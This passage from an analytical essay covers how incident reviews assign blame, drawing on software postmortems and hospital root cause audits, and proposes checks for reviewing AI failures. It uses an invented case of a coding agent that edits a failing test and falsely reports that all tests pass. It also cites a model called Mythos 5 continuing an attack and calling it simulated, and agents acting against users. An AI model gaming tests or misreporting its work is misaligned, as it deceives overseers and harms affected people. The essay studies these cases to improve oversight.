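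He also argues that an action that looks careless in hindsight made sense to the person at the time, and that reviewers should find out why. In the triage case, the obvious finding is that the nurse accepted a wrong rating. A reviewer who asks why she accepted it might learn that nearly all the ratings she had seen were right, and that rereading every note would have left her other desk unattended.

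According to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, the company holds blameless reviews after incidents whose outcome surprised people. Employees meet to build a timeline together, draw lessons from it and recommend changes. Google also commonly holds a review when an on-call engineer has to step in, for instance to undo a release, and anyone with a stake in an incident can ask for one. Senior engineers there check the draft, including whether the planned fixes have the right priority.

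PagerDuty also tells reviewers to ask "what" and "how" rather than "who" or "why", because "why" pushes people to justify themselves. Reviewers should start the timeline before the incident and work forward, and invite someone from another team to question the team's assumptions. They should also write about an unnamed "responder", on the grounds that anyone could have made the same mistake.

That wording may help people talk, but it assumes that a comparable person would have done the same, which is what the substitution test is meant to determine. Google's reviewers similarly assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. This is a sensible way to begin an interview, but a review needs evidence to report it as a finding.

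Blameless language may make a review more candid about colleagues without making it any fairer to outsiders. The triage vendor's engineers could follow all these rules and still agree that the contractor's software caused the miss, since nobody in the room would feel accused.

### Whether people report more when they are safe from punishment

Allspaw supports his claim with argument rather than data. Google writes that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures for this. In a later chapter, the company says its experience shows that blameless reviews make systems more reliable. A company that takes postmortems seriously probably also spends more on testing and monitoring, so it would be hard to say which of these prevented the outages.

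Google gives an example of how it rewards openness. One of its engineers released a change that took down a critical service, then reversed it within four minutes. The engineer described the incident at a company-wide meeting in 2014, received two small bonuses from colleagues and was applauded by an audience that included the founders. But this failure was easy to admit because the engineer had fixed it quickly. A better test would be how the company treats someone who ignored a warning for a month.

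Hospitals rely on the same reasoning. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), an expert panel's guidance for American hospitals, warns that even the impression that a review led to punishment can permanently damage later reviews. Silence would be especially harmful for near misses, which the guidance says are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they resemble. Because a near miss injures no one, a hospital may never hear of it unless staff report it.

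A rise in reports could mean that staff are reporting a larger share of failures or that more things are going wrong, so an organisation needs a separate count of failures to compare with the reports. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 100 failures in each of two years. Staff report 40 of them in the first year and 70 in the second, after the company promises not to punish anyone. That would be good evidence that the promise increased reporting, especially if reporting stayed flat at a similar company that made no such promise. AI developers could make this comparison more easily than most organisations, since they can search their transcripts for failures that nobody reported.

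### What companies say in public

Most blameless reviews stay inside the company. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public accounts of software failures. ITOps Times reported in 2021 that the VOID held 1,803 reports on 598 organisations, and that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause.

Much of the gap may have an explanation other than evasion. In the talk *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, Nash (2022), an analyst at the company behind the database, says it includes social media posts, status pages and news articles as well as full postmortems. People don't expect a root cause analysis in a status update. Nash also objects to the term "root cause" because it gives reviewers an artificial place to stop and can lead them to blame someone. Some companies may avoid the term for the same reason and list contributing causes instead.

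When a report does name a cause, readers usually have only the company's word for it. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, cautions that public incident reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete. Analysing more of them doesn't solve this. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* used a language model to extract root causes and other details from 348 of the VOID's reports. Researchers can use that method to count the causes that companies gave, but not to check whether they were right.

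Some public reports are candid, however. Nash quotes a 2019 report on an outage that GitLab, a software company, narrowly avoided. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a security certificate had expired and, after asking everyone, that the company had lost the key it needed to issue a new one. GitLab wrote that the certificates came from a trial installation and that it had never meant to use them in its live service. It added that its production team had been small at the time, with several members still learning the job.

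An outsider could hardly have discovered any of this, but GitLab risked little by admitting it because its customers had not suffered an outage. Nash also quotes the engineer Fred Hebert, who says near misses are easier to study because they come without the pressure and blame that follow a real incident. GitLab's openness about a near miss is therefore weak evidence of how open a company would be after its model had harmed someone.

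### "I should have caught that"

A review can stop too early even when nobody accuses anyone. In an example from the consultancy Great Circle, an engineer tells a review meeting "I should have caught that" and promises to be more careful. The others respect the honesty and move on without discussing the slow dashboard, the release process that skipped a small trial, the instructions that were 18 months out of date, or the schedule that made skipping a check seem reasonable.

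Great Circle advises the person running the meeting to respond to this explanation by asking what the engineer was seeing at the time and what made the action seem right, rather than accepting it or arguing with it. "We should have caught that" needs the same response, because it spreads the blame across a team without explaining any more.

This is a consultant's opinion without data, but it fits what Du and colleagues found about users of generative AI. The triage nurse may be right to blame herself, but her promise to be more careful won't help the nurse on the next shift, who has the same screen and the same two desks.

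### How hospitals rank causes and fixes

The National Patient Safety Foundation renamed root cause analysis "root cause analysis and action", or RCA2, because it thought the old name was misleading. "Root cause" suggests a single cause, and "analysis" suggests that the work ends once the team finds it.

Under the guidance, a hospital chooses which events to review by risk, which combines how severe the harm could plausibly have been with how likely it is to happen. A close call that could have killed a patient can therefore get the same attention as a death. A team of four to six people starts within 72 hours and should finish in 30 to 45 days. People involved in the event are interviewed but can't join the team, because they might steer it away from their own role or, out of guilt, insist on excessive fixes.

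Keeping the people involved in an incident off the review team deals directly with self-serving attribution, but only by individuals. A hospital that follows this rule is still investigating itself. An AI company could likewise exclude the people who trained the model and fill the team with colleagues whose shares would lose just as much value.

The guidance also recommends five "rules of causation" for describing causes. Relias Media's *Five rules to follow with root-cause analysis* explains that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, uses these rules to counter investigators' biases. The first rule is that a statement must clearly show how the cause led to the harm. The National Patient Safety Foundation also rejects "human error" as a root cause, because if a well-trained person made a mistake while trying to do the job properly, something in the system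 made that mistake easier.

A statement such as "the nurse did not follow our guidance" would therefore fail. An acceptable version might say that the screen accepted a rating with one click while one nurse covered two desks, which made an unchecked rating more likely and so delayed the patient's treatment. But the vendor could also write that the contractor's software cut the note short, so the model never received the mention of a numb arm and rated the patient too low. That statement shows a clear causal link and blames no individual, but it omits the model's failure to account for jaw pain. Rules about wording can improve how each cause is described, but they don't ensure that every cause is listed.

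The guidance has influenced later audits most through its ranking of fixes, which the Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. Fixes rank higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Strength | Examples from the guidance | What it could mean in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct device; a simpler process | The software refuses to send the model an incomplete note. |
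| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a dose independently; more staff; checklists | The nurse rates the patient before seeing the assistant's rating. |
| Weaker | One person checking another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | The nurse checks the assistant's rating, and the vendor reminds staff to do so. |

Someone who checks an AI's answer can be swayed by it, which can't happen if they work out their own answer without seeing the AI's. The vendor's advice to treat every rating as a suggestion relies on checking, so it belongs in the weakest group.

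Each review should produce at least one fix from the top two groups. One named person, not a committee, is responsible for carrying out each fix by a set date, and the hospital measures whether it worked. After installing a new hand-gel dispenser, for example, the hospital might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients to see whether staff use the gel, then check whether infections fall.

### What the audits found

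In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 reviews that a large American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. In 106 of these, the review teams proposed 499 fixes. (The abstract gives 731, but the detailed results and the average of 4.7 per review both fit 499.) Training was the most common fix at 20.0%, followed by changes to a process at 19.6% and reinforcing an existing policy at 15.2%. Only 4.8% were changes to the physical environment.

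In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The review team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed reminding staff of the policy.

Over the eight years, the hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left in patients, or roughly one per 11,000 operations at about 35,000 operations a year. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events recurred because the fixes were poor. This is plausible, but the count doesn't prove it. To tell whether the reviews helped, we would need to know how many cases there would have been without them.

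The 196 reviews that proposed no fixes may reveal more about self-interest. The hospital classified them as "standard of care met, no action needed". Its own staff made that judgment, and they recommended no change in about two-thirds of the reviews. Some patients do suffer complications despite good care, so outside doctors could reread a sample of the 196 cases to check whether the hospital had been too easy on itself.

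Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, sorted recommendations by type and graded their strength. They covered all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Of the 227 reviews, 165 had no strong recommendations and 31 had only weak ones. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* (2023), which pooled research from several countries, found that under 7% of recommendations were strong.

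"Weak" here describes the type of fix, not its measured effect. The ranking is based on long experience in safety engineering, but Kellogg and colleagues point out that no trials have tested whether root cause analysis or the fixes it produces prevent harm. The audits therefore show that hospitals mostly choose fixes that safety engineers expect to do little, but not how many patients were harmed as a result.

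The preference for weak fixes may be self-serving, since training costs managers far less than redesigning equipment and leaves the burden with staff. It may also reflect limited resources, because a team with a few weeks, no engineer and no budget would recommend training even if its members had nothing to protect. The audits don't show which explanation is right. Comparing reviews of the hospital's own mistakes with reviews of faults in equipment it had bought could help. If the same teams demanded redesign only when a supplier would have to pay for it, self-interest would be the better explanation.

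### Why the reviews disappoint

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes a hospital where a surgical team put the wrong lens in a patient's eye. The review found that the surgeon and an assistant had each brought a lens into the operating room, that the assistant's was the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better records and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital got the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

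The review had correctly identified the second lens in the room as a cause, but the hospital chose fixes that relied on people being careful. An accurate attribution can therefore still lead to a poor remedy, although one case can't show how common this is. Similarly, an AI company may candidly list the causes of a failure and still not fix them.

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems in all. Local staff usually run the investigations, without the training of professional accident investigators. They have a deadline and must keep working with the people they interview. They may therefore stop at a cause that is convenient for everyone and leave out anything the organisation thinks it can't change. Hospitals also tend to study each incident alone. Estimates of the share of recommendations they carry out range from 45% to 70%.

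The problem most relevant to AI is what Peerally and colleagues call "many hands". Equipment makers and other suppliers often contribute to a failure, but a hospital has no power over them, so its review may assign the whole problem to the hospital. In the triage case, the hospital can retrain its nurses but not the vendor's model. If its review recommends only retraining the nurses, readers may think the nurses were the main cause. The hospital would then have blamed itself too much, which helps the vendor even though the vendor had no part in writing the review.

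### What changed in England

In August 2022 England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, explain that it was meant to replace blaming individuals with studying the whole system, and that it became compulsory from autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Trusts now have more freedom to choose which incidents to investigate in depth, so that they can spend more time on improvements.

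*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one large mental health trust. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 2. The clearest gains were in involving patients and families and in looking at the whole system. Scores for avoiding blame language also rose, but with so few reports the difference could be due to chance. The scale was designed for the new kind of report, which gave those reports an advantage.

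The recommended fixes did not improve in the same way. The weakest kind made up 82% of them before the change and 89% after it. One recommendation in the new reports was that "professionals should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", which is hard to distinguish from telling people to try harder.

The percentages hide part of the picture, because the new reports made more than twice as many recommendations.

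| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports studied | 7 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Recommendations above the weakest group | 10 | 15 |
| In-depth investigations in a year | 28 | 7 |

On average, each new report contained more of the better fixes, about 2.1 compared with 1.4, but also many more weak ones. The trust also carried out far fewer investigations. If the seven older reports were typical, all 28 would have contained about 40 of the better fixes, compared with 15 in a year under the new system. The comparison suggests that reviewers can learn to write about systems without becoming much better at changing them. It doesn't prove that the reform failed, since the time it saved may have led to improvements that don't appear in these reports. The incidents also differed, because all seven newer reports concerned homicides or other non-accidental deaths.

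### Who answers for the decisions

Protecting a nurse from punishment is easy to defend, but the same protection can also cover the manager who gave her two desks and the executive who released the assistant after testing it mainly on typical cases. Google's rule against indicting "any individual or team" makes no exception for people with power. If reviewers assume that executives, too, did the right thing with the information they had, they can't conclude that an executive ignored a warning.

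Peerally and colleagues accept that system faults cause most errors, but argue that people should still be held accountable when investigators find neglect or blatant misconduct. The National Patient Safety Foundation also excludes some acts from its no-punishment rule, including crimes, abuse of patients and deliberately unsafe behaviour. A review team that finds such an act hands the case to whoever set up the review.

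Publishing a review helps outsiders hold a company to account, but it can also make the review less honest. The guidance quotes a NASA safety panel, which warned that investigators whose reports may become public face pressure to find someone at fault, and that people then filter what they tell the investigators. A company can ease this conflict by publishing the decision and its reasons without naming anyone. OpenAI did roughly this in its second account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, though it did not say whether the same people would decide on the next release.

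Defenders of blameless reviews reply that people can be accountable for repairing the conditions that led to a failure. Allspaw writes that engineers are "very much on the hook" for making the company safer. The hospital guidance extends this accountability to top leaders. Each recommended fix should be approved or rejected, preferably by the chief executive, and the team should receive a written reason for any rejection. According to the guidance, only top leaders can accept a risk on the organisation's behalf.

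This works well for the second failure. If the vendor's chief executive had refused to pay for a test with long notes because it would delay a launch, and another hospital then missed a patient, nobody could claim that the danger had been unforeseeable. It helps less with the first failure, when there is no record of a refusal, and it works only if the team dares to recommend something expensive.

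Whether a blameworthy act is dealt with also depends on who sees the record. Under the guidance, each organisation defines which acts deserve blame, and its own managers usually set up the review. Those managers can deal with a nurse who came to work drunk, but not with a chief executive who knowingly released a dangerous product. That case has to go to a regulator or a court, which may never learn of it unless someone inside the company reports it.

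## Checks that keep a review of an AI failure honest

A company can decide in advance how its reviewers will look for causes, so that it doesn't have to rely on an employee speaking up about a manager's bad decision. This makes it harder to leave out a cause without anyone noticing. The checks below are in the order a company would use them. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. For individual checks, "tested" means that researchers compared results with and without the check, "tried" means that investigators have used it on real incidents without such a comparison, and "reasoned" means that only an argument supports it.

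| When | Check | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Fix the severity scale and who decides | Reasoned | Hospitals and software companies do this, but nobody has measured its effect on attribution. |
| Before | Keep what a replay needs | Reasoned | Greenblatt and his colleagues could not replay OpenAI's incident with the main model, because they had no access to it. |
| At the start | Write rival explanations and what would refute each | Tested in part | Clinicians who argued for other diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, but a meta-analysis found no overall gain from attempts to reduce the bias. |
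| During | Judge decisions without knowing the outcome | Tested | In three of four emergency cases, doctors who read no ending rated the care higher than doctors who read a bad one. |
| During | Swap in another person or model | Tried | Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's attack on its next turn, while Mythos 5 declined 23% of the time. |
| During | Replay with one factor changed | Tried | Replays helped change Anthropic's first explanation. |
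| During | Treat a model's self-explanation as a claim to test | Tried | Mythos 5 went ahead about as often after seeing signs that its target was real. |
| When writing | Give a counterfactual, a decision-maker and a confidence level for each major cause | Reasoned | None |
| When writing | Match fixes to causes | Reasoned | Audits show that hospitals mostly choose weak fixes, but not that this check would help. |
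| Afterwards | Date and explain revisions | Tried | Anthropic explained in September why its July account had gone wrong. |
| Afterwards | Let an outsider classify the case separately | Tried | Outsiders found a different motive for the Hugging Face attack than OpenAI had first given. |

Hiding the outcome has been tested only in the sense that it changed doctors' ratings. Nobody has shown that it leads to more accurate reviews of AI failures.

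### A coding agent and a one-cause draft

In an invented case, a payroll firm uses a vendor's coding agent to update its tax software. The new code gets the tax wrong for part-time staff, so a test fails. The agent changes the test's expected answer instead of fixing the code, then reports that all tests pass. An engineer at the payroll firm approves the change within a minute, and 1,900 people receive the wrong pay.

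The vendor's first draft gives one cause: "The customer's engineer approved the change without reviewing it, contrary to our guidance." This is true, and the vendor could publish it the same afternoon.

### Before an incident

If a company decides how serious a failure is only after it happens, it can pick a level that doesn't require a full review. Official categories may not prevent this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this incident didn't fit cleanly into either category.

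On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers what it will report, how it will disclose it and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. Both steps are useful, but a rule that applies only to misalignment could miss a failure that staff have blamed on a customer or a faulty test. It is safer to base the severity scale on actual and plausible harm, whatever the suspected cause. An incident that fits no level should get the higher of the two nearest levels until someone outside the product team has reviewed it.

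The company also has to decide which records to keep. Besides the usual logs and version records, Ezell and colleagues recommend saving the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, adds copies of the test environment, the settings and random seeds, and the instructions and exact version of any model used as a judge. Without that model's instructions and version, an outsider can't check how it sorted the evidence.

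Privacy and storage costs limit how long a company can keep these records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. The researchers suggest keeping records for longer when an agent does risky work, such as handling money. In the payroll case, employees notice the error on payday, 24 days after the change. A vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days would have six days left to save those from the day of the change.

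Finally, the company should name the person who can order replays and the person who decides when the review may stop. Neither should have approved the product's release. This keeps them from judging their own decision, though it doesn't make them independent of the company.

### At the start

Before anyone settles on a cause, the reviewers make a table of rival explanations and the evidence that would count against each. The company's own decisions get a separate row. They overlap with the other rows, since the company also chose the training data, but the reviewers might overlook them without a separate row.

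| Where the cause might lie | Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples taught the model to change failing tests. | A version trained without those examples changes tests just as often. |
| Model | This model is unusually ready to change tests. | Other models do so just as often in the same situation. |
| Operator | The engineer was careless. | Most engineers approve the same change on the same screen. |
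| Context | The vendor's software shortened a long session and dropped the customer's instruction to leave the tests alone. | The agent changes the test just as often with the instruction restored. |
| Company decision | The vendor chose an approval screen that hides changes to tests. | Engineers approve just as often when the screen shows the change. |

Since long lists of alternatives can increase hindsight bias, the vendor could divide the five rows among several people. Someone who didn't work on the product should write the explanation that would embarrass the vendor most.

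Insurers could press for the last row. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, a full analysis would cover how the product's design affected the user's understanding of what the agent could do. Its model is aviation, where investigators study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. But insurers have a stake too, since they would save money if the cause turned out to be one the policy excludes.

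Reviewers also need a way to record an explanation they can neither confirm nor rule out. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with geographic information, a reviewer marks each proposed cause as supported, insufficient or rejected. "Insufficient" means the cause is plausible but necessary evidence is missing. The reviewer must then choose one primary cause. Choosing only one is convenient for a benchmark, but in a postmortem it would hide failures that arise from a combination of causes.

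Reviewers can easily mistake missing evidence for evidence against a cause. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find the causes of failures in large computer systems, points out that a search that times out or covers the wrong period doesn't show that a symptom was absent. If the vendor searches its logs for the customer's instruction and the search fails, the context explanation stays at "insufficient".

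Instructions can make a language model look harder for rival explanations when it investigates a failure. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 50 failed agent runs whose causes people had already identified. After a model gave its first diagnosis, they told it either to reconsider that diagnosis, or to challenge it and look for evidence the model had not yet read. They scored the diagnoses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed causes and wrong ones.

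| Investigating model | First diagnosis | After reconsidering | After challenging it and searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

For Opus 4.8, nearly all the gain came from the instruction to search, while GPT-5.5 gained just as much from reconsidering. On two sets of much shorter records, the first pass had already covered most of the evidence, and further rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones. A vendor should therefore ask for another round only while the model still has evidence to read. Raj and colleagues tested accuracy, not self-interest, so the method may do nothing to correct a model's leniency towards agents like itself.

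### During the investigation

The vendor can find out whether the engineer was unusually careless by testing engineers who have not heard of the case. It gives 20 of them a dozen changes to approve or reject on the original screen, and 17 approve the payroll change, so most engineers would have made the same mistake. Another 20 review the same dozen on a screen that shows the edited test, and only six approve the payroll change.

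The reviewers check the vendor's own decision the same way. Its product lead had decided in March to hide changes to tests because customers found them distracting. Ten designers from other teams read that proposal among several others, without knowing what happened later. Seven ask for a warning when an agent changes the answer that a test checks for. The risk was therefore visible beforehand to people doing similar work, although the product lead's colleagues may have heard about the incident or guessed why someone was asking.

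The vendor then has to choose where to start the replays. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, with the effects of an early bad decision appearing only many steps later. In the payroll case, the vendor's software dropped the instruction 40 steps before the agent changed the test. The replays should start at the point where the instruction was dropped, with it restored to its original place. Putting it in the latest message would exaggerate its effect, since reminders to Mythos 5 worked best when they were recent.

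The vendor runs each version 100 times. To estimate how often wrong pay would reach employees, it multiplies the share of runs in which the agent changes the test by the share of engineers who approve.

| What the vendor changes | Agent changes the test | Engineers approve | Wrong pay goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 85% | 53% |
| Restores the instruction | 14% | 85% | 12% |
| Uses another model | 20% | 85% | 17% |
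| Shows the edited test on the screen | 62% | 30% | 19% |

When the vendor asked the agent why it had changed the test, it wrote that it believed the test was out of date. If that belief drove the change, the agent should mostly leave the test alone after reading that the payroll firm had confirmed the test's expected answer that morning. The vendor writes this prediction down before running anything, so that it can't reinterpret the result afterwards. With the confirmation in the record, the agent changes the test in 57 of 100 runs, compared with 62 without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the stated belief explains little.

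The result makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. Misalignment is most plausible in the 14 runs where the agent changed the test despite the restored instruction, so those runs deserve the closest reading.

Asking more questions may not produce a better explanation. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It fell back on saying that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Its answers also varied with the wording of the question. The vendor should try several wordings, including an open one such as "What is happening here?", before mentioning that anything went wrong.

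### When writing the review

The vendor can now write a counterfactual for each major cause. Restoring the instruction would have cut the risk by 41 percentage points, using the other model by 36, and showing the edited test by 34. As in the triage case, these reductions overlap, so they aren't shares of the blame. The vendor can also write that 17 of 20 others approved the same change as the engineer.

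When a cause involves a choice, the review should give the role of the person who made it. For example, "The screen hid changes to tests" becomes "our product lead decided in March to hide changes to tests". The role is usually enough, and leaving out the name avoids exposing an employee to strangers.

The confidence levels should follow from the evidence. With 14 changes in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 22%, still far below 62%. The approval rate on the clearer screen comes from only 20 people and could be from about 15% to 52%, so the vendor can be more confident about the dropped instruction than about how much the screen mattered. It has not retrained the model, so the data explanation stays at "insufficient".

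The revised draft might read:

> Our agent changed a test so that wrong code would pass. Our software had dropped the customer's instruction to leave the tests alone, and the model changed tests more readily than another model we tried (high confidence in both). In March our product lead had decided to hide such changes on the approval screen, which probably made approval more likely (moderate confidence). The customer's engineer approved the change, as 17 of 20 other engineers did. We do not know whether our training data taught the model to do this.

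The engineer is still in the account, but the vendor's own choices now make up most of it.

Each cause then needs a fix or a stated reason for leaving it alone. The only fix in the first draft was a reminder to customers. The fixes in the revised draft are software that never drops a customer's instructions, a screen that shows changed tests, and further training for the model. The first two fixes would lower the estimated risk to about 4% (0.14 × 0.30). The vendor should rerun the replays after each fix to check that the fix deals with the cause.

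### After publication

Anthropic's September account showed what had changed since July and why. *Diviner* gives another reason to date revisions. Postmortems often mix what people knew during an incident with what they learned later, which can make a decision look worse than it was.

If the vendor retrains its model two months later without the suspect examples, and the new version changes the test in only 30 of 100 runs, the vendor should add training data to the causes listed in the review. It should keep the old text available, with the date of the change and the new result beside it.

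An outsider should classify the case from the same evidence before reading the vendor's conclusion, and the vendor should print that classification even if it differs from its own. The terms of the outsider's work matter as much as the label "outsider." Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had power over their text and that its comments had led only to minor changes. Publishing the evidence also lets people the company did not choose check the conclusion. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, so others could build on its analysis.

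In the payroll case, the outsider might name the model as the main cause, while the vendor names the dropped instruction. Both causes are inside the company, so this disagreement wouldn't suggest that the vendor was shifting blame.

### A test across many reviews

Suppose a company and a panel of outsiders separately decide whether the main cause of each of 20 failures lay inside or outside the company. A contractor's error counts as outside, while the company's failure to test the contractor's work counts as inside. A single disagreement over an outside cause could be an honest difference of opinion. But over many cases, if neither side is biased, the company should sometimes choose an inside cause when the panel chooses an outside one, as well as the reverse.

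| | Outsiders: inside cause | Outsiders: outside cause |
|---|---|---|
| Company: inside cause | 6 | 1 |
| Company: outside cause | 9 | 4 |

They agree on ten cases, which say nothing about who leans which way. In nine of the other ten, only the company blames an outside cause. If each disagreement were as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

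p = 2 × [C(10,0) + C(10,1)] / 2¹⁰ = 2 × (1 + 10) / 1024 ≈ 0.02

This calculation is a two-sided sign test, in which C(10,k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of ten. A p-value of 0.02 is fairly good evidence that the two sides classify failures differently.

The result is fragile, however. If one of the nine cases were counted the other way, the split would be eight to two and p would rise to about 0.11. If three of the nine came from the same dispute with one contractor, they should arguably count as one case, making the split seven to one and p about 0.07. Both sides therefore need to agree before they start on what counts as an outside cause and what counts as a separate case. With fewer than six disagreements, p stays above 0.05 even if the split is completely one-sided.

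The choice of cases can also bias the test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) coded 336 public reports and found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how independently the agents acted. The 20 cases should therefore come at random from the company's full internal list. Gathering 20 could take time. METR's May 2026 study of agents at four large developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, an average of 11 per developer, according to The Decoder.

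A low p doesn't show which side is right or why they differ. The company may have seen logs that the outsiders never saw. The outsiders know that the product failed, so hindsight may lead them to blame its maker too readily. Some outsiders may also gain from a particular answer. The registry's researchers, for example, disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it a commercial interest in finding agents dangerous. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because both sides may rely on the same incomplete records.

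Planted faults could help separate the biases of the company's reviewers from those of the outsiders. Engineers could cause 20 failures in test copies of the product, ten through its own code and ten through a supplier's software, and have both groups judge the cause of each without being told the answer. If the outsiders blame the product for four of the ten supplier faults, and the company's reviewers blame it for only one, the outsiders probably lean against the company. But nobody's reputation depends on a planted failure, so the company's reviewers may be fairer in this exercise than in a real review.

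### What the checks cost

The full procedure takes weeks, but some laws require a report within days. A company can meet a short deadline by reporting the facts and listing the rival explanations as "insufficient". *Diviner* argues well for this, though the practice may look evasive. People keep investigating when a finding is unresolved, but a plausible, unsupported finding can send them in the wrong direction. The company can make urgent repairs before it knows the cause. The payroll vendor can show changed tests on its screen within a day, and should save the full procedure for failures near the top of its severity scale.

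Legal exposure is harder to avoid. Almost every line of the revised draft would help someone who wanted to sue the vendor. The legal protection for the NTSB's reports doesn't cover a company's own review, and using roles instead of names protects employees but not the company. The company's lawyers will therefore have good reasons to prefer the first draft. If the company had promised before the incident to publish each major cause, their cuts would at least be easier to spot.

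Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help attackers or competitors. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends publishing records without the details that would enable immediate misuse, and releasing sensitive findings in stages. In its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers couldn't check the withheld evidence, but they knew where evidence was missing. A company reviewing its own failure can similarly mark which causes depend on withheld material.

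Reviewers can also fill in the forms for show. A reviewer who already favours one cause can write down four weak alternatives and reject them all in ten minutes. One warning sign is that a company's final causes always match its first drafts. If they match in all of 40 reviews, either the first drafts were remarkably accurate or the procedure isn't catching their errors. An outsider could find out which by repeating the full procedure on five of those reviews, chosen at random.

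A company can also fall into the opposite habit of blaming itself automatically. "We take full responsibility" can sound more honest than "our supplier's software failed" even when the supplier was at fault, and research on annual reports suggests that accepting blame can make managers look more in control. The sign test can detect this habit because it is two-sided. If the company alone blamed itself in nine of the ten disagreements, p would again be about 0.02. Unwarranted self-blame also harms the supplier's other customers, because the supplier may never repair its software and they won't know to protect themselves.
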